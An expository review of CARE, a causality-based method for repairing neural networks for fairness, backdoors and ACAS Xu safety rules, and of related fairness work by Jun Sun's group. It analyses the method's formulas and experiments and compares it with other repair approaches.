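# Causality-based repair of neural networks and adaptive fairness improvement in the work of Jun Sun and colleagues

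## What is being repaired, and what causal analysis means here

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it used to break, while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. The requirement might be that the network gives men and women favourable answers equally often, or that it never recommends a dangerous manoeuvre in a certain situation. The usual remedy is retraining, running the training process again, often on altered data. Other methods edit the trained network directly.

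In 2022 Jun Sun, a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University, co-wrote two papers that approach the problem through causal analysis. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* presents CARE, a method that looks for the parts of a network most responsible for a fault and adjusts only those. Bing Sun, Jun Sun and Long H. Pham of Singapore Management University wrote it with Jie Shi of Huawei Singapore. In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Mengdi Zhang and Jun Sun use a similar analysis to decide which existing kind of fairness method suits a given network. Jun Sun also supervised the doctoral research of both first authors, in Bing Sun's case jointly with a colleague.

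Sun's background is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. In a *Research Statement*, Sun (2023) describes AI safety as an application area for that work and counts fairness, robustness and privacy among the safety properties that need checking.

### Debugging as a search for causes

A programmer who finds a wrong result in an ordinary program can trace it back to the line of code that produced it and fix that line. Sun and colleagues hold that for programs and neural networks alike, "debugging and repairing are essentially reasoning over causality". But a network has no such lines. It consists of neurons, small units that each hold a number, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance a person's age, education and working hours. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the numbers from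 the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. Neurons between the input and output layers are called "hidden" neurons. Training means finding good weights.

CARE's running example is a small network, with 139 neurons and five hidden layers, that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Even in a network this small, all the neurons may contribute to a wrong prediction. Jun Sun said in an interview with Alvin Lee, published by the university's research office in February 2022, that one can hold every neuron responsible for a wrong result. This is true but doesn't help to repair the network. Sun therefore treated responsibility as a matter of degree and measured which neurons contribute "consistently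 and significantly" to wrong results. He was cautious about the effect of changing those neurons, saying "maybe it will somehow fix the output".

The abstract of Sun's July keynote talk, *Neural Network Fairness*, states without the earlier caution that causality analysis can "systematically identify the cause of discrimination" and repair the network effectively. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, an overview from outside the group, agree that wrong predictions come from a combination of network structure, input data and interactions among neurons, with no single erroneous component. If so, "the cause" is an overstatement. This kind of analysis can only rank neurons, and experiments are needed to determine whether the top-ranked neurons are a good place to intervene.

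### The repair problem

Sun and colleagues state the problem as follows. Take a network $N$, a space of possible inputs $S$, and a property $\varphi$ that $N$ breaks. Construct a network $M$ that satisfies $\varphi$ on $S$ and has the smallest possible semantic distance from $N$, where the semantic distance is

$$P(N(x) \neq M(x)),$$

the probability that the two networks give different predictions for the same input. CARE neither adds neurons nor removes them, so $M$ differs from $N$ only in its weights.

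The experiments use the difference in accuracy between $N$ and $M$ instead of this distance, which is a much weaker test. Suppose both networks answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 88% of people. The accuracy difference is zero, but if the networks err on different people, they disagree about 24% of the population. A repair could therefore change who gets which answer without changing the accuracy. The substitute still has some merit, because a repair that corrects wrong predictions also moves $M$ away from $N$, and that should not count against it.

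A newer formulation drops the minimisation and requires only that the violation end up below one threshold and the loss of accuracy stay within another. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, use it in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. CARE comes close to this in practice, since it reports a failure whenever a repair reduces accuracy by more than 3%.

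### Three faults

CARE needs a number for how badly a network violates a given property, and it defines separate measures for unfairness, backdoors and broken safety rules.

They call a network fair when the probability of each possible prediction differs between groups by no more than a tolerance $\xi$. In the running example, the rates at which the network predicts a high income for women and for men differ by 1.30 percentage points, so the network fails when $\xi$ is 1%. They concede that they use such a strict limit only for illustration.

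A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Lee gives the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes an unauthorised person for a member of the organisation. In CARE's experiments the trigger is a small white square in the corner of a picture. The network performs normally on clean pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test does not detect the backdoor. The backdoor is measured by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A network counts as backdoor-free when this rate is below $\xi$.

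The safety rules concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks each turn five sensor readings into one of five manoeuvre advisories. A safety rule limits the acceptable advice for some range of readings. It might, for instance, forbid a sharp turn while the other aircraft is far away. Earlier researchers had shown that some of the networks break such rules, and CARE aims to repair three of these networks.

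Their measure is the violation rate, the share of tested inputs on which the network breaks the rule. It suits its purpose less well than the other two measures. Sun and colleagues write that in safety-critical systems all such properties "must be satisfied strictly", but under their definition a network passes if its violation rate is below $\xi$. A network with a low rate on the sampled inputs may also break the rule on inputs that were not sampled.

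### Measuring unfairness

For a protected attribute with two values, such as gender in most datasets, the gap in CARE's definition goes by the name of statistical parity difference. Zhang and Sun write it as

$$|P[Y = l \mid F = 0] - P[Y = l \mid F = 1]|,$$

where $Y$ is the prediction, $l$ the favourable prediction and $F$ the protected attribute. To deal with several protected attributes at once, they use the group discrimination score. One computes the favourable rate for every combination of the attributes and takes the largest difference between any two.

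Their example is a network trained on Adult Income, the same census dataset under another name. Two genders and two racial categories (white and non-white) make four groups, and the network predicts a high income for 14.4%, 39.6%, 9.0% and 28.5% of their members. The group discrimination score is 39.6 − 9.0 = 30.6 percentage points. The paper lists 39.6% for white women and 14.4% for white men. These labels are probably swapped, because men are the favoured group elsewhere in the paper, but swapping them back doesn't change the score. The gap is 24.9 points for gender alone and 11.9 for race alone, so checking one attribute at a time would have understated the worst disparity.

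The causal discrimination score measures discrimination against individuals. It is the fraction of inputs for which changing only the person's protected attributes can change the prediction. Each such input is called an individual discriminatory instance. For the Adult Income network, the score is 10.3% for gender and 17.9% for gender and race together.

A network can have a large gap between groups but little individual discrimination. Zhang and Sun also trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its rates of favourable predictions differ by 15.1 percentage points between racial groups, but changing race alone alters the prediction for only 2.8% of inputs. If both scores were computed on the same records, most of the gap must come from other attributes that correlate with race in the data. A method can therefore shrink the group gap without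 changing individual discrimination, or the reverse.

### Causal models and forced values

A structural causal model describes how a set of quantities determine one another. Every variable has an equation,

$$x_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(x_i), u_i),$$

that computes it from its direct causes $\mathrm{Pa}(x_i)$ and from an outside influence $u_i$. A probability distribution over the outside influences completes the model. The expression $do(x = \beta)$ stands for an intervention: strike out the equation for $x$, put the value $\beta$ in its place, and let everything downstream follow.

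Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medicine. Age affects how fast a patient recovers, and it also affects whether the patient gets the medicine, since doctors may think it too risky for people over 70. Patients who take it may then recover faster than the rest even if it does nothing. Giving it to people regardless of age removes the distortion. For a treatment $x$ that is either present or absent, the average causal effect on an outcome $y$ is

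$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x = 0)].$$

Causal analysis is far easier for a neural network than in medicine, where researchers run trials because nobody knows the true equations. Both 2022 papers build on *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), which points out that an ordinary layered network is already a structural causal model. Each neuron's equation computes its value from the previous layer, and outside influences enter only at the input. An experimenter can hold any neuron at any value and run the network again. Asiaee (2026) adds in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that nothing random remains inside the network once the input and the intervention are fixed, so the averages in the formula are taken only over inputs. This way of reading a network is now standard in research on the inner workings of AI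 models, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

A toy network shows how causal effect differs from correlation. Let the input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let two hidden neurons $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and let the output be $y = 2A + 0 \cdot B$. When the network runs normally, $B$ predicts the output perfectly, because $y$ is 2 whenever $B$ is 1 and 0 whenever $B$ is 0. If we force $B$ to 1, the average of $y$ over the inputs is 1. If we force $B$ to 0, the average is still 1, so the average causal effect of $B$ is zero. The same calculation for $A$ gives 2. Adjusting the weights that feed $B$ would therefore repair nothing, despite its perfect correlation with the output.

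Neurons in practice take a continuous range of values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare the expected output at one forced value with a baseline, which is the average expected output over all the values the experimenter might force. The 2022 papers replace the output $y$ with a measure of the fault itself, such as the amount of unfairness, and extend the analysis from inputs to hidden neurons.

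CARE contrasts all this with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a neuron. It overstates the difference when it says that gradient methods rest on statistical correlations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that, if inputs do not cause one another, a gradient is itself the causal effect of an infinitesimally small intervention on one particular input. Its weakness is that it is local. Where the network's response is flat, the gradient is zero even if a larger change would greatly affect the output.

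Forcing a neuron's value can also mislead when neurons are redundant. If the toy network instead output the larger of $A$ and $B$, holding $A$ at 0 would leave every prediction unchanged because $B$ would still carry the signal, even though $A$ alone would have been enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such redundancy as widespread in neural networks and as the main hazard for causal methods. This hazard is directly relevant to CARE and the adaptive method because both score neurons one at a time.

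### The network's causes and society's

The causal model describes a computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that they are looking for the influence of an input on the function the network has learned, not for causal structure in the data. They assume that inputs do not cause one another, though an outside cause may affect several of them. The assumption is reasonable for images, where changing one pixel does not change its neighbours. Both 2022 papers make the same assumption for census and credit records, where it is hard to believe because education affects occupation and age affects marital status.

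In this setting, $do(\text{gender} = \text{female})$ overwrites only the gender entry in a record. Occupation, working hours and all other entries keep their values, even where past discrimination affected them. A network can therefore have a low causal discrimination score and still reproduce, through those other entries, the unequal treatment that shaped the data.

The published figures suggest how much this can matter. CARE reports a gender gap of 1.30 points for its census network, while Zhang and Sun report 24.9 points for theirs, trained on the same dataset. The networks are not identical, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from the inputs used to measure the gap. CARE's fairness experiments drew each attribute independently, so gender carried no information about occupation or hours. Comparing women with men in such a sample amounts to forcing the gender entry. Zhang and Sun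 appear to have scored actual records, in which gender is correlated with many other attributes. A lender who tested a network on independently drawn inputs could find a gap of about one point, and then see one of more than twenty among real applicants.

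## How CARE finds responsible neurons and changes their weights

CARE treats the 1.30-point gender gap in its census network as a fault to repair, with a gap of at most 1 point as the goal. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Check the property. If the network already satisfies it, CARE returns the network unchanged.
2. Score every hidden neuron by its causal attribution, an estimate of how much it contributes to the fault.
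3. Sort the scores and keep the top 10% of neurons.
4. Search for new weights for those neurons with particle swarm optimisation (PSO). The search ends when a candidate network satisfies the property, when 10 iterations in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 iterations.
5. Compare accuracy before and after. If it has fallen by more than 3 percentage points, CARE reports "Significant accuracy drop!".
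6. Check the property again. CARE returns the repaired network if it passes, and otherwise reports "Not able to repair the network!".

After an accuracy failure, Sun and colleagues advise rerunning the search with a larger α, which controls how much accuracy counts. They give no such advice for the other failure, and CARE does not try different neurons.

The fairness check follows a method that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) presented in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*. It feeds sampled inputs through the network and counts how often each group receives each prediction. Sampling continues until the estimated rates are within a chosen tolerance of the true ones, at a chosen level of confidence. In the 2021 paper's census example, the tolerance was half a percentage point and the fairness limit was 10 points. CARE's limit of 1 point leaves much less room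 for error, and its census repair reduced the gap by 0.6 points, only slightly more than that tolerance. Sun and colleagues do not give the tolerance for CARE's check.

### Scoring the neurons

The causal attribution of a hidden neuron $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x = \beta)],$$

the average amount of the fault, $y$, when the neuron is held at the value $\beta$. To estimate it, CARE samples inputs, runs the network with the neuron held at $\beta$, and averages $y$ over the results.

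For unfairness, CARE takes pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, and $y$ is the difference between the network's scores for the favourable class on the two inputs. For backdoors, $y$ is the network's score for the attacker's chosen class, on either clean or triggered inputs.

For safety rules, $y$ is the score of a desirable class, so higher values are better. If CARE ranks these neurons from the highest score down, as it does for the other faults, it selects neurons whose forced values push the network towards acceptable advice. Intervening on them may still be useful, but the neurons' scores no longer measure how much they contribute to the fault.

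In the census network, scoring took about 120 seconds and 12,400 samples. The 139 neurons probably include 13 inputs and two outputs, which would leave 124 hidden neurons with 100 samples each. CARE then kept 13 neurons, 10% of the total. Sun and colleagues' plot of the scores shows that these 13 are spread across all five hidden layers, with four in each of the first two, three in the third and one in each of the last two. A method that repairs one layer at a time could not have adjusted them together.

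### The missing baseline

CARE adapts its score from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, but omits their step of subtracting a baseline from the average. For fairness, this omission can reverse the ranking of neurons.

In an illustrative network with two hidden neurons, neuron $A$ copies gender, coded as 0 or 1, neuron $B$ copies some other attribute, and the output is $A + B$. Changing a person's gender changes the output by 1, entirely through $A$. Holding $A$ at any fixed value removes this difference, so $A$ gets an attribution of 0, while holding $B$ at any fixed value leaves the difference unchanged, so $B$ gets an attribution of 1. The formula therefore ranks $B$ first, although $B$ has nothing to do with the unfairness.

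To tell the two neurons apart, we can compare each result with the unfairness of the network running normally. That unfairness is 1, and it falls to 0 when we fix $A$ but stays at 1 when we fix $B$. Subtracting the baseline of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the average over all forced values, would not help, because both neurons would score 0.

So a high fairness score means that the network remains sensitive to gender, or becomes more so, while the neuron is held fixed. The neuron itself may not carry information about gender, though in a network with many layers some high-scoring neurons may. A formula can also pick useful neurons without measuring responsibility. The problem is smaller for backdoors, because a neuron that pushes the network towards the attacker's class raises $y$ when it is held at a high value.

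Three of CARE's four authors later restored the comparison with normal running. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) score a neuron by

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[y_c] - \mathbb{E}[y_c \mid do(x = x')]\,\right|,$$

where $y_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. With unfairness in place of $y_c$ and a fixed value for $x'$, this formula would give $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 0. But Sun and colleagues designed the score for backdoors, and in their experiments they shift the neuron's normal value by a constant instead of fixing it. Such a shift leaves the effect of gender on $A$ intact, so $A$ would score 0 as well.

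### Choosing the forced value

CARE's formula also needs a value for $\beta$, but Sun and colleagues do not explain in the CARE paper how they choose it. The README of *care*, the code repository that sunbingsmu published, directs users to the scripts for each network but gives no rule for $\beta$ either.

In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues describe CARE's score as an average over many sampled values of $\beta$, which is the best evidence of how the score is computed. The pseudocode in the CARE paper is consistent with this description, since $do(x)$ appears in it without a value. If the description is right, CARE ranks neurons by the quantity that Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract as a baseline.

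The 2024 paper abandons this approach partly because trying many values for every neuron takes a lot of computation. The values also tend to come from the neuron's range on the sampled inputs, and a neuron that responds only to a backdoor trigger may stay at zero on all clean inputs. The newer score therefore sets $x' = ax + b$, with $a = b = 1$ in the experiments, which adds 1 to the neuron's value. In 14 backdoored networks, this score picked out 90.3% of the neurons that stood out only on triggered inputs and 26.7% of those that stood out only on clean ones.

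### Searching for new weights

PSO imitates the way flocks of birds and schools of fish move together. It works with a group of candidate solutions called particles. In CARE, the position of a particle is a list of weights for all the selected neurons, so each position corresponds to one version of the network. At every iteration, particle $i$ gets a new velocity $v_i$ and then a new position $x_i$:

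$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + R(0, c_1)(p_i - x_i) + R(0, c_2)(p_g - x_i),$$

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the best position this particle has reached, $p_g$ is the best position any particle has reached, and $R(0, c)$ is a random number between 0 and $c$. The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, and the other two pull it towards $p_i$ and $p_g$. CARE uses 20 particles, with $\omega = 0.8$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 0.41$.

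Suppose each particle holds a single weight, and one particle is at 0.50 with velocity 0.10. Its own best position is 0.40, the group's best is 0.20, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.3. The new velocity is 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.03, so the particle moves to 0.47.

Sun and colleagues prefer PSO to genetic algorithms, which they consider inefficient in large search spaces. PSO can also work directly with the rates CARE tries to reduce, such as the share of wrong predictions, because it only compares their values at different positions. Ordinary training follows gradients and needs a smooth substitute for such a rate, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no prediction and so gives no direction to follow.

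The published description of the search is incomplete. In it, all particles start at the network's original weights with zero velocity. Every term in the velocity equation is then zero, so no particle would ever move. The implementation must scatter the particles in some way, and the amount of scatter affects how far the search moves from the original weights.

The census run also did not follow the stated stopping rule. The search ended at iteration 17 because the previous 10 iterations had brought no improvement, so it must have found its best weights by iteration 7. Those weights gave a gap of 0.70 points, which is below the limit, so the search should have stopped as soon as it found them. Either this run did not use the check inside the loop, or that check produced a different result from the final one.

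### The fitness function

PSO needs a single number to decide which position is best. CARE uses

$$\text{fitness} = (1 - \alpha)\,UB + \alpha\,(1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

where lower is better and $UB$, for "undesirable behaviour", measures the fault. For backdoors it is the attack success rate and for safety rules the violation rate. For fairness it is the share of sampled people whose prediction changes when only their protected attribute changes.

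Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and a network has 88% accuracy and a $UB$ of 10%. Its fitness is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.116. A candidate with 87% accuracy and a $UB$ of 4% has a fitness of 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.112, which is lower, so the search would choose it. If the candidate's accuracy were 86%, its fitness would be 0.120, and the search would keep the original.

Losing one point of accuracy is worthwhile only if $UB$ falls by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ points, which is four points at $\alpha = 0.8$ and a quarter of a point at $\alpha = 0.2$.

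The census repair used $\alpha = 0.8$. It reduced the gap by 46%, from 1.30 to 0.70 points, and accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The whole process took 240 seconds on a dual-core computer.

### Choices for the user

The right $\alpha$ depends on the network. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the accuracy of the census network fell to 0.83, a loss large enough for CARE to report a failure. The unfairness of a network trained on bank marketing data fell from 5.44 points to 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only to 3.68 at $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha$ above 0.7, this network was more accurate than before the repair, because the search also optimises accuracy.

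Sun and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each task after looking at such results, settling on values between 0.1 and 0.8. They leave automating this choice to future work. A user should therefore expect to run the search several times, and should test the final network on data not used to choose $\alpha$.

Sun and colleagues also had to choose how many neurons to adjust. Each additional neuron adds all its weights to the search, but selecting too few may leave out neurons that matter. They use 10% throughout and compare it only with adjusting every weight.

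CARE can score neurons in any hidden layer, but in the image networks Sun and colleagues apply it only to the dense layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They leave out the convolutional layers, which detect local features such as edges and textures. This keeps the search manageable in networks with up to 107,595 neurons. However, if a fault arises in a convolutional layer, CARE can only compensate for it in the dense layers that follow.

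CARE avoids retraining, but it still needs data, because the accuracy term requires inputs with known correct answers. Backdoor removal also requires the trigger, which a defender rarely has. Sun and colleagues therefore reconstruct an approximate trigger with an existing technique and add it to the test images. They use the test images both to guide the search and to measure the attack success rate afterwards, so the result is weaker evidence about new images than one from a separate test set would be.

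### Two kinds of fairness

CARE's fairness search minimises individual discrimination, but Sun and colleagues report its success as a smaller gap between groups. Two of them had distinguished these kinds of fairness in the 2021 paper and pointed out that methods for finding individual cases of discrimination cannot verify that a network is fair.

The two measures are related in CARE's experiments because gender is independent of all other attributes in the sampled inputs. Let $a$ be the share of people who would get the favourable prediction only as men, and $b$ the share who would get it only as women. Individual discrimination is then $a + b$, and the group gap is $|a - b|$. If the search removed all individual discrimination, the group gap would also be zero.

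A partial repair does not guarantee this. Suppose $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 4%, so individual discrimination is 9% and the gap is 1 point. A repair that removes only the cases in $b$ reduces individual discrimination to 5% but raises the gap to 5 points. The search would score this as an improvement. During the search, CARE checks the gap only to decide when to stop.

The census figures suggest that individual discrimination was much higher than the group gap. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the search would accept a two-point loss of accuracy only if individual discrimination fell by at least eight points, assuming that it measured accuracy on data similar to that used in the final check. The original network must then have treated at least 8% of the sampled people differently according to gender, even though its group gap was only 1.30 points. Sun and colleagues do not report individual discrimination before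 and after the repair, although the search was designed to reduce it.

### Disagreement and accuracy

The search also uses accuracy as a proxy for disagreement between the original and repaired networks, because the fitness function contains only accuracy. It therefore does not penalise a candidate that changes many predictions but maintains its accuracy.

In the census repair, the error rate rose from about 12% to about 14%, so the original and repaired networks may disagree about as few as 2% of people or as many as 26%. Running both networks on the same inputs and counting the disagreements would give the actual figure, without needing the correct answers.

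## How well CARE works, and how it compares with retraining

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on twelve repair tasks: six cases of unfairness, three backdoors and three broken safety rules. Each repair took between two and nine minutes.

### Results for the three faults

The fairness tests used three small networks: the census network, one trained on a German dataset of 1,000 records to rate people's creditworthiness, and one that predicts whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit. Sun and colleagues set the limit on the gap between groups at 1 percentage point so that every network would fail at first.

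| Network | Protected attribute | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Census | Age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Census | Gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit | Age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit | Gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank | Age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

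The gap shrank by 61.9% on average. In three of the six cases the gap stayed above 1 point, so by its own rules CARE should have reported that it could not repair the network. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that CARE "successfully repairs all neural networks". They also mention 5 points as a more realistic limit, and the three cases that started above that limit all ended below it.

The credit network's perfect accuracy is suspicious. Models trained on this dataset usually misjudge about a quarter of new applicants, so the score was probably measured on the network's training data. If so, the score is weak evidence that the repair left predictions for new applicants intact.

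For the backdoor tests, Sun and colleagues trained networks to recognise traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing, and planted a backdoor with a 4 × 4-pixel trigger in each. CARE reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to below 1% in all three networks. Accuracy fell by 0.03 points for traffic signs and 0.4 points for digits, and rose by 0.6 points for clothing.

These are the best results in the paper, but they apply to the reconstructed trigger and the reused test images. A real attacker would use the original trigger on new pictures, and the paper gives no success rate for that. The experiments also test only triggers that are patches pasted onto a picture, not the semantic backdoors of the group's 2024 paper, where the trigger is a natural feature of the scene.

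Sun and colleagues tested safety repairs on one rule for each of the three ACAS Xu networks. For each network, they sampled 10,000 inputs on which it broke the rule and 10,000 on which it behaved correctly. Repair reduced the violation rate on the first set from 100% to 0.65%, 0.01% and 0%. The repaired networks broke no rules on the second set, though they may still have changed their advice in ways the rules allow.

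At a rate of 0.65%, the first network still gave forbidden advice for about 65 of the 10,000 inputs. The second did so for about one. The test found no violations by the third, but with a sample of this size, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level.

### Does it matter which neurons CARE selects?

To test the causal ranking, Sun and colleagues repeated all twelve repairs with the same number of neurons chosen by gradient, with the same number chosen at random, and with the search free to change every weight in the network. The averages below come from the paper's individual results, because some averages in its text do not match them. For random selection in the fairness tasks, for instance, the text gives an average accuracy loss of 8.9 points, but the individual results average 11.8.

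| Neurons adjusted | Unfairness: reduction | Unfairness: accuracy loss (points) | Backdoors: reduction in attack success | Safety: reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's top 10% | 61.9% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Chosen at random | 73.7% | 11.8 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 | 36.2% | 74.2% |

For backdoors and safety rules, the search clearly removed more of the fault when it adjusted the neurons CARE selected. Accuracy hardly changed in most of these tasks, whichever neurons the search adjusted.

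Repairing randomly chosen neurons reduced the fairness gap more than repairing the neurons CARE chose, but it lowered accuracy much more. A network can close any gap by giving everyone the same answer. About three quarters of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that always predicts a low income is right about three quarters of the time. The alternatives left the census network with accuracies between 0.70 and 0.78. Some of them may have come close to this useless solution, so CARE's smaller reduction is more valuable.

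The comparison also favoured CARE in several ways. Sun and colleagues tuned α, the weight on accuracy, for CARE and reused those values for the alternatives. The gradient method ranked neurons by their influence on the favourable score, while CARE ranked them by a measure of unfairness, so the two differed in more than the use of causality. The search over all weights ran for only as long as CARE and did not fully converge.

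One fairness result is hard to reconcile with the search procedure. In the census repair for gender, where α was 0.8, random selection lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The search should accept such a loss only if individual discrimination falls by about 45 points, but Zhang and Sun measured individual discrimination of only 10.3% for gender in a network they trained on the same dataset. If CARE's network was at all similar, the search should have kept the original weights. In that case, either the search did not work as described or it measured accuracy on quite different data.

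### The argument against retraining

Sun and colleagues accept that retraining is "natural and often effective", but say that it can be difficult and expensive, and that nothing guarantees the retrained network will be free of the fault. They conclude only that changing a network without retraining is preferable "in certain scenarios".

Their experiments do not test this conclusion, because none of the three rival methods they ran is a retraining method:

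- **DTMC** is the repair method from the 2021 fairness paper. It builds a simplified probabilistic model of the network, called a Markov chain, to find sensitive neurons, and then adjusts their weights. It reduced unfairness by 45.1% on average and cost 2.2 points of accuracy.
- **NNRepair** locates faulty neurons from patterns of activity and solves a set of constraints to find new weights within a single layer. On two networks taken from NNRepair's own experiments, it reduced attack success by 19.3%, against 99.9% for CARE. Accuracy fell by 5.9 and 1.5 points respectively.
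- **PRDNN** turns the repair into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem with efficient exact solution methods. It reduced safety violations by 97.4%, against 99.6% for CARE, but lost slightly less accuracy.

The argument about guarantees also applies to CARE. Its search can fail, as three of the fairness cases show, and its final check relies on samples. Anyone can run the same check on a retrained network, so neither approach has an advantage on this point.

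Some other methods do offer proofs. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain that PRDNN and similar methods can cover a whole region of inputs by enforcing the requirement at each corner of the region. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of input values, so a box-shaped region has 32 corners for the five sensor readings of ACAS Xu but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 × 28-pixel picture. Their method, PatchPro, avoids this by adding small correcting networks and training them until a verification tool can prove that the combined network is correct throughout a chosen region.

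Whether CARE needs fewer resources than retraining depends on the network and the kind of retraining. In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared CARE with their own method, BIRDNN, on the same three ACAS Xu networks and the same computer. One version of BIRDNN retrains the network. The original training data are not public, so it samples new inputs and uses the network's own outputs as the correct answers. Where an output breaks the rule, it substitutes the most similar acceptable outputs.

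This retraining was faster than CARE on all three networks, taking 1.3, 87 and 175 seconds compared with CARE's 201, 198 and 370 seconds. The retrained networks behaved correctly on all test inputs, but the two methods had different test sets, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

The other version of BIRDNN uses the same kind of search as CARE but ranks neurons more simply, by how much their values differ between inputs that break the rule and inputs that do not. This ranking took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 36 to 41 seconds for CARE's, and the repair removed every violation in the test sample. The ranking measures correlation, which the CARE paper considered a poor basis for repair, but the causal analysis was unnecessary, at least for these three networks.

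### A broader comparison on wrong predictions

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 16 methods on five image-recognition networks with 8 to 249 layers. Unlike CARE's backdoor tests, it used separate data for repairing a network, choosing the best version and measuring the final result.

The study covers only ordinary wrong predictions. You et al. deliberately did not evaluate the methods on backdoors or fairness faults, and they included CARE because earlier work had shown that it could also correct wrong predictions. Their results therefore do not show how well CARE repairs the faults it was designed for.

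The methods fall into three groups according to what they change. Six model-level methods mostly retrain the whole network on added or selected data, two layer-level methods change particular layers, and eight neuron-level methods, including CARE, change selected neurons or weights. On average, model-level methods raised accuracy by 0.17% relative to its original value, while neuron-level methods lowered it by 1.01%. Model-level methods also corrected more of the original mistakes, 14.8% compared with 7.3%.

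These averages make retraining look safer than it was. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in five of the 30 combinations of a model-level method and a network. Sun and colleagues classed these cases as inapplicable and gave no scores for them, so the averages appear to leave them out. CARE did not reduce accuracy by that much on any of the five networks.

CARE also preserved accuracy better than the neuron-level average suggests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects and animals, accuracy fell from 86.22% to 86.03%. It did not change on a variant of that dataset or on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. But CARE repaired little on ImageNet, where search-based neuron-level methods like it corrected less than 0.34% of the mistakes. In a statistical ranking across all networks, CARE placed in the sixth of eight groups for accuracy and in the third of seven for correcting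 mistakes, where it tied with two methods that fine-tune the network on altered pictures.

You and colleagues also counted the predictions that were right before a repair and wrong afterwards. Model-level methods spoiled 1.94% of predictions on average and neuron-level methods 1.72%, so changing only selected neurons did little, on average, to protect the rest of the network's behaviour. Search-based methods tended to do better, and one of them, Arachne, spoiled only 0.48%.

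The running times do not consistently support the claim that retraining takes a lot of computing time. On ImageNet, CARE took 65 hours, while the three model-level methods that worked took 12, 26 and 35 hours. On the digit network, CARE took four and a half minutes, while the model-level methods took from one minute to more than three days.

### Tests on backdoors, adversarial inputs and fairness

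In their 2026 paper on Shapley-guided repair, Xinyu Sun and colleagues tested CARE on problems closer to its original purpose. These were backdoors, unfairness and adversarial inputs, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause a mistake. Each test included a method that trains the network further. The researchers have a stake in the comparisons, because their paper promotes a competing method, SHARPEN, and one of them, Wanwei Liu, also co-wrote the BIRDNN paper.

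For backdoors, they used three networks and three kinds of trigger: a block of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the whole picture. They repaired each network with 1,000 test pictures and measured attack success on the rest. On the two networks for smaller pictures, CARE reduced attack success by 96% on average. Accuracy fell by about 5% on average and by 13.4% in the worst case, far more than in CARE's own paper. SAU, which trains the network to unlearn the backdoor, did much worse on these two networks, reducing attack success by 84% and accuracy by 24%.

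On VGG16, a larger network that works with 224 × 224 pixel images, the order was reversed. CARE reduced attack success by less than 2% for every trigger, while SAU reduced it by 34% to 96% and slightly improved accuracy. CARE took more than 39,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, and spent most of that time scoring neurons. SHARPEN took about 181 seconds. A larger network has more neurons to score and takes longer to run for each one.

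In the backdoor procedure that Xinyu Sun and colleagues describe, SHARPEN finds suspicious neurons by comparing the network with a clean copy from before the attack. Few defenders would have such a copy, and those who did could use it instead of repairing the network. SHARPEN's lead over CARE may therefore be smaller in practice, but its use of a clean copy does not explain why CARE failed on VGG16 when SAU did not.

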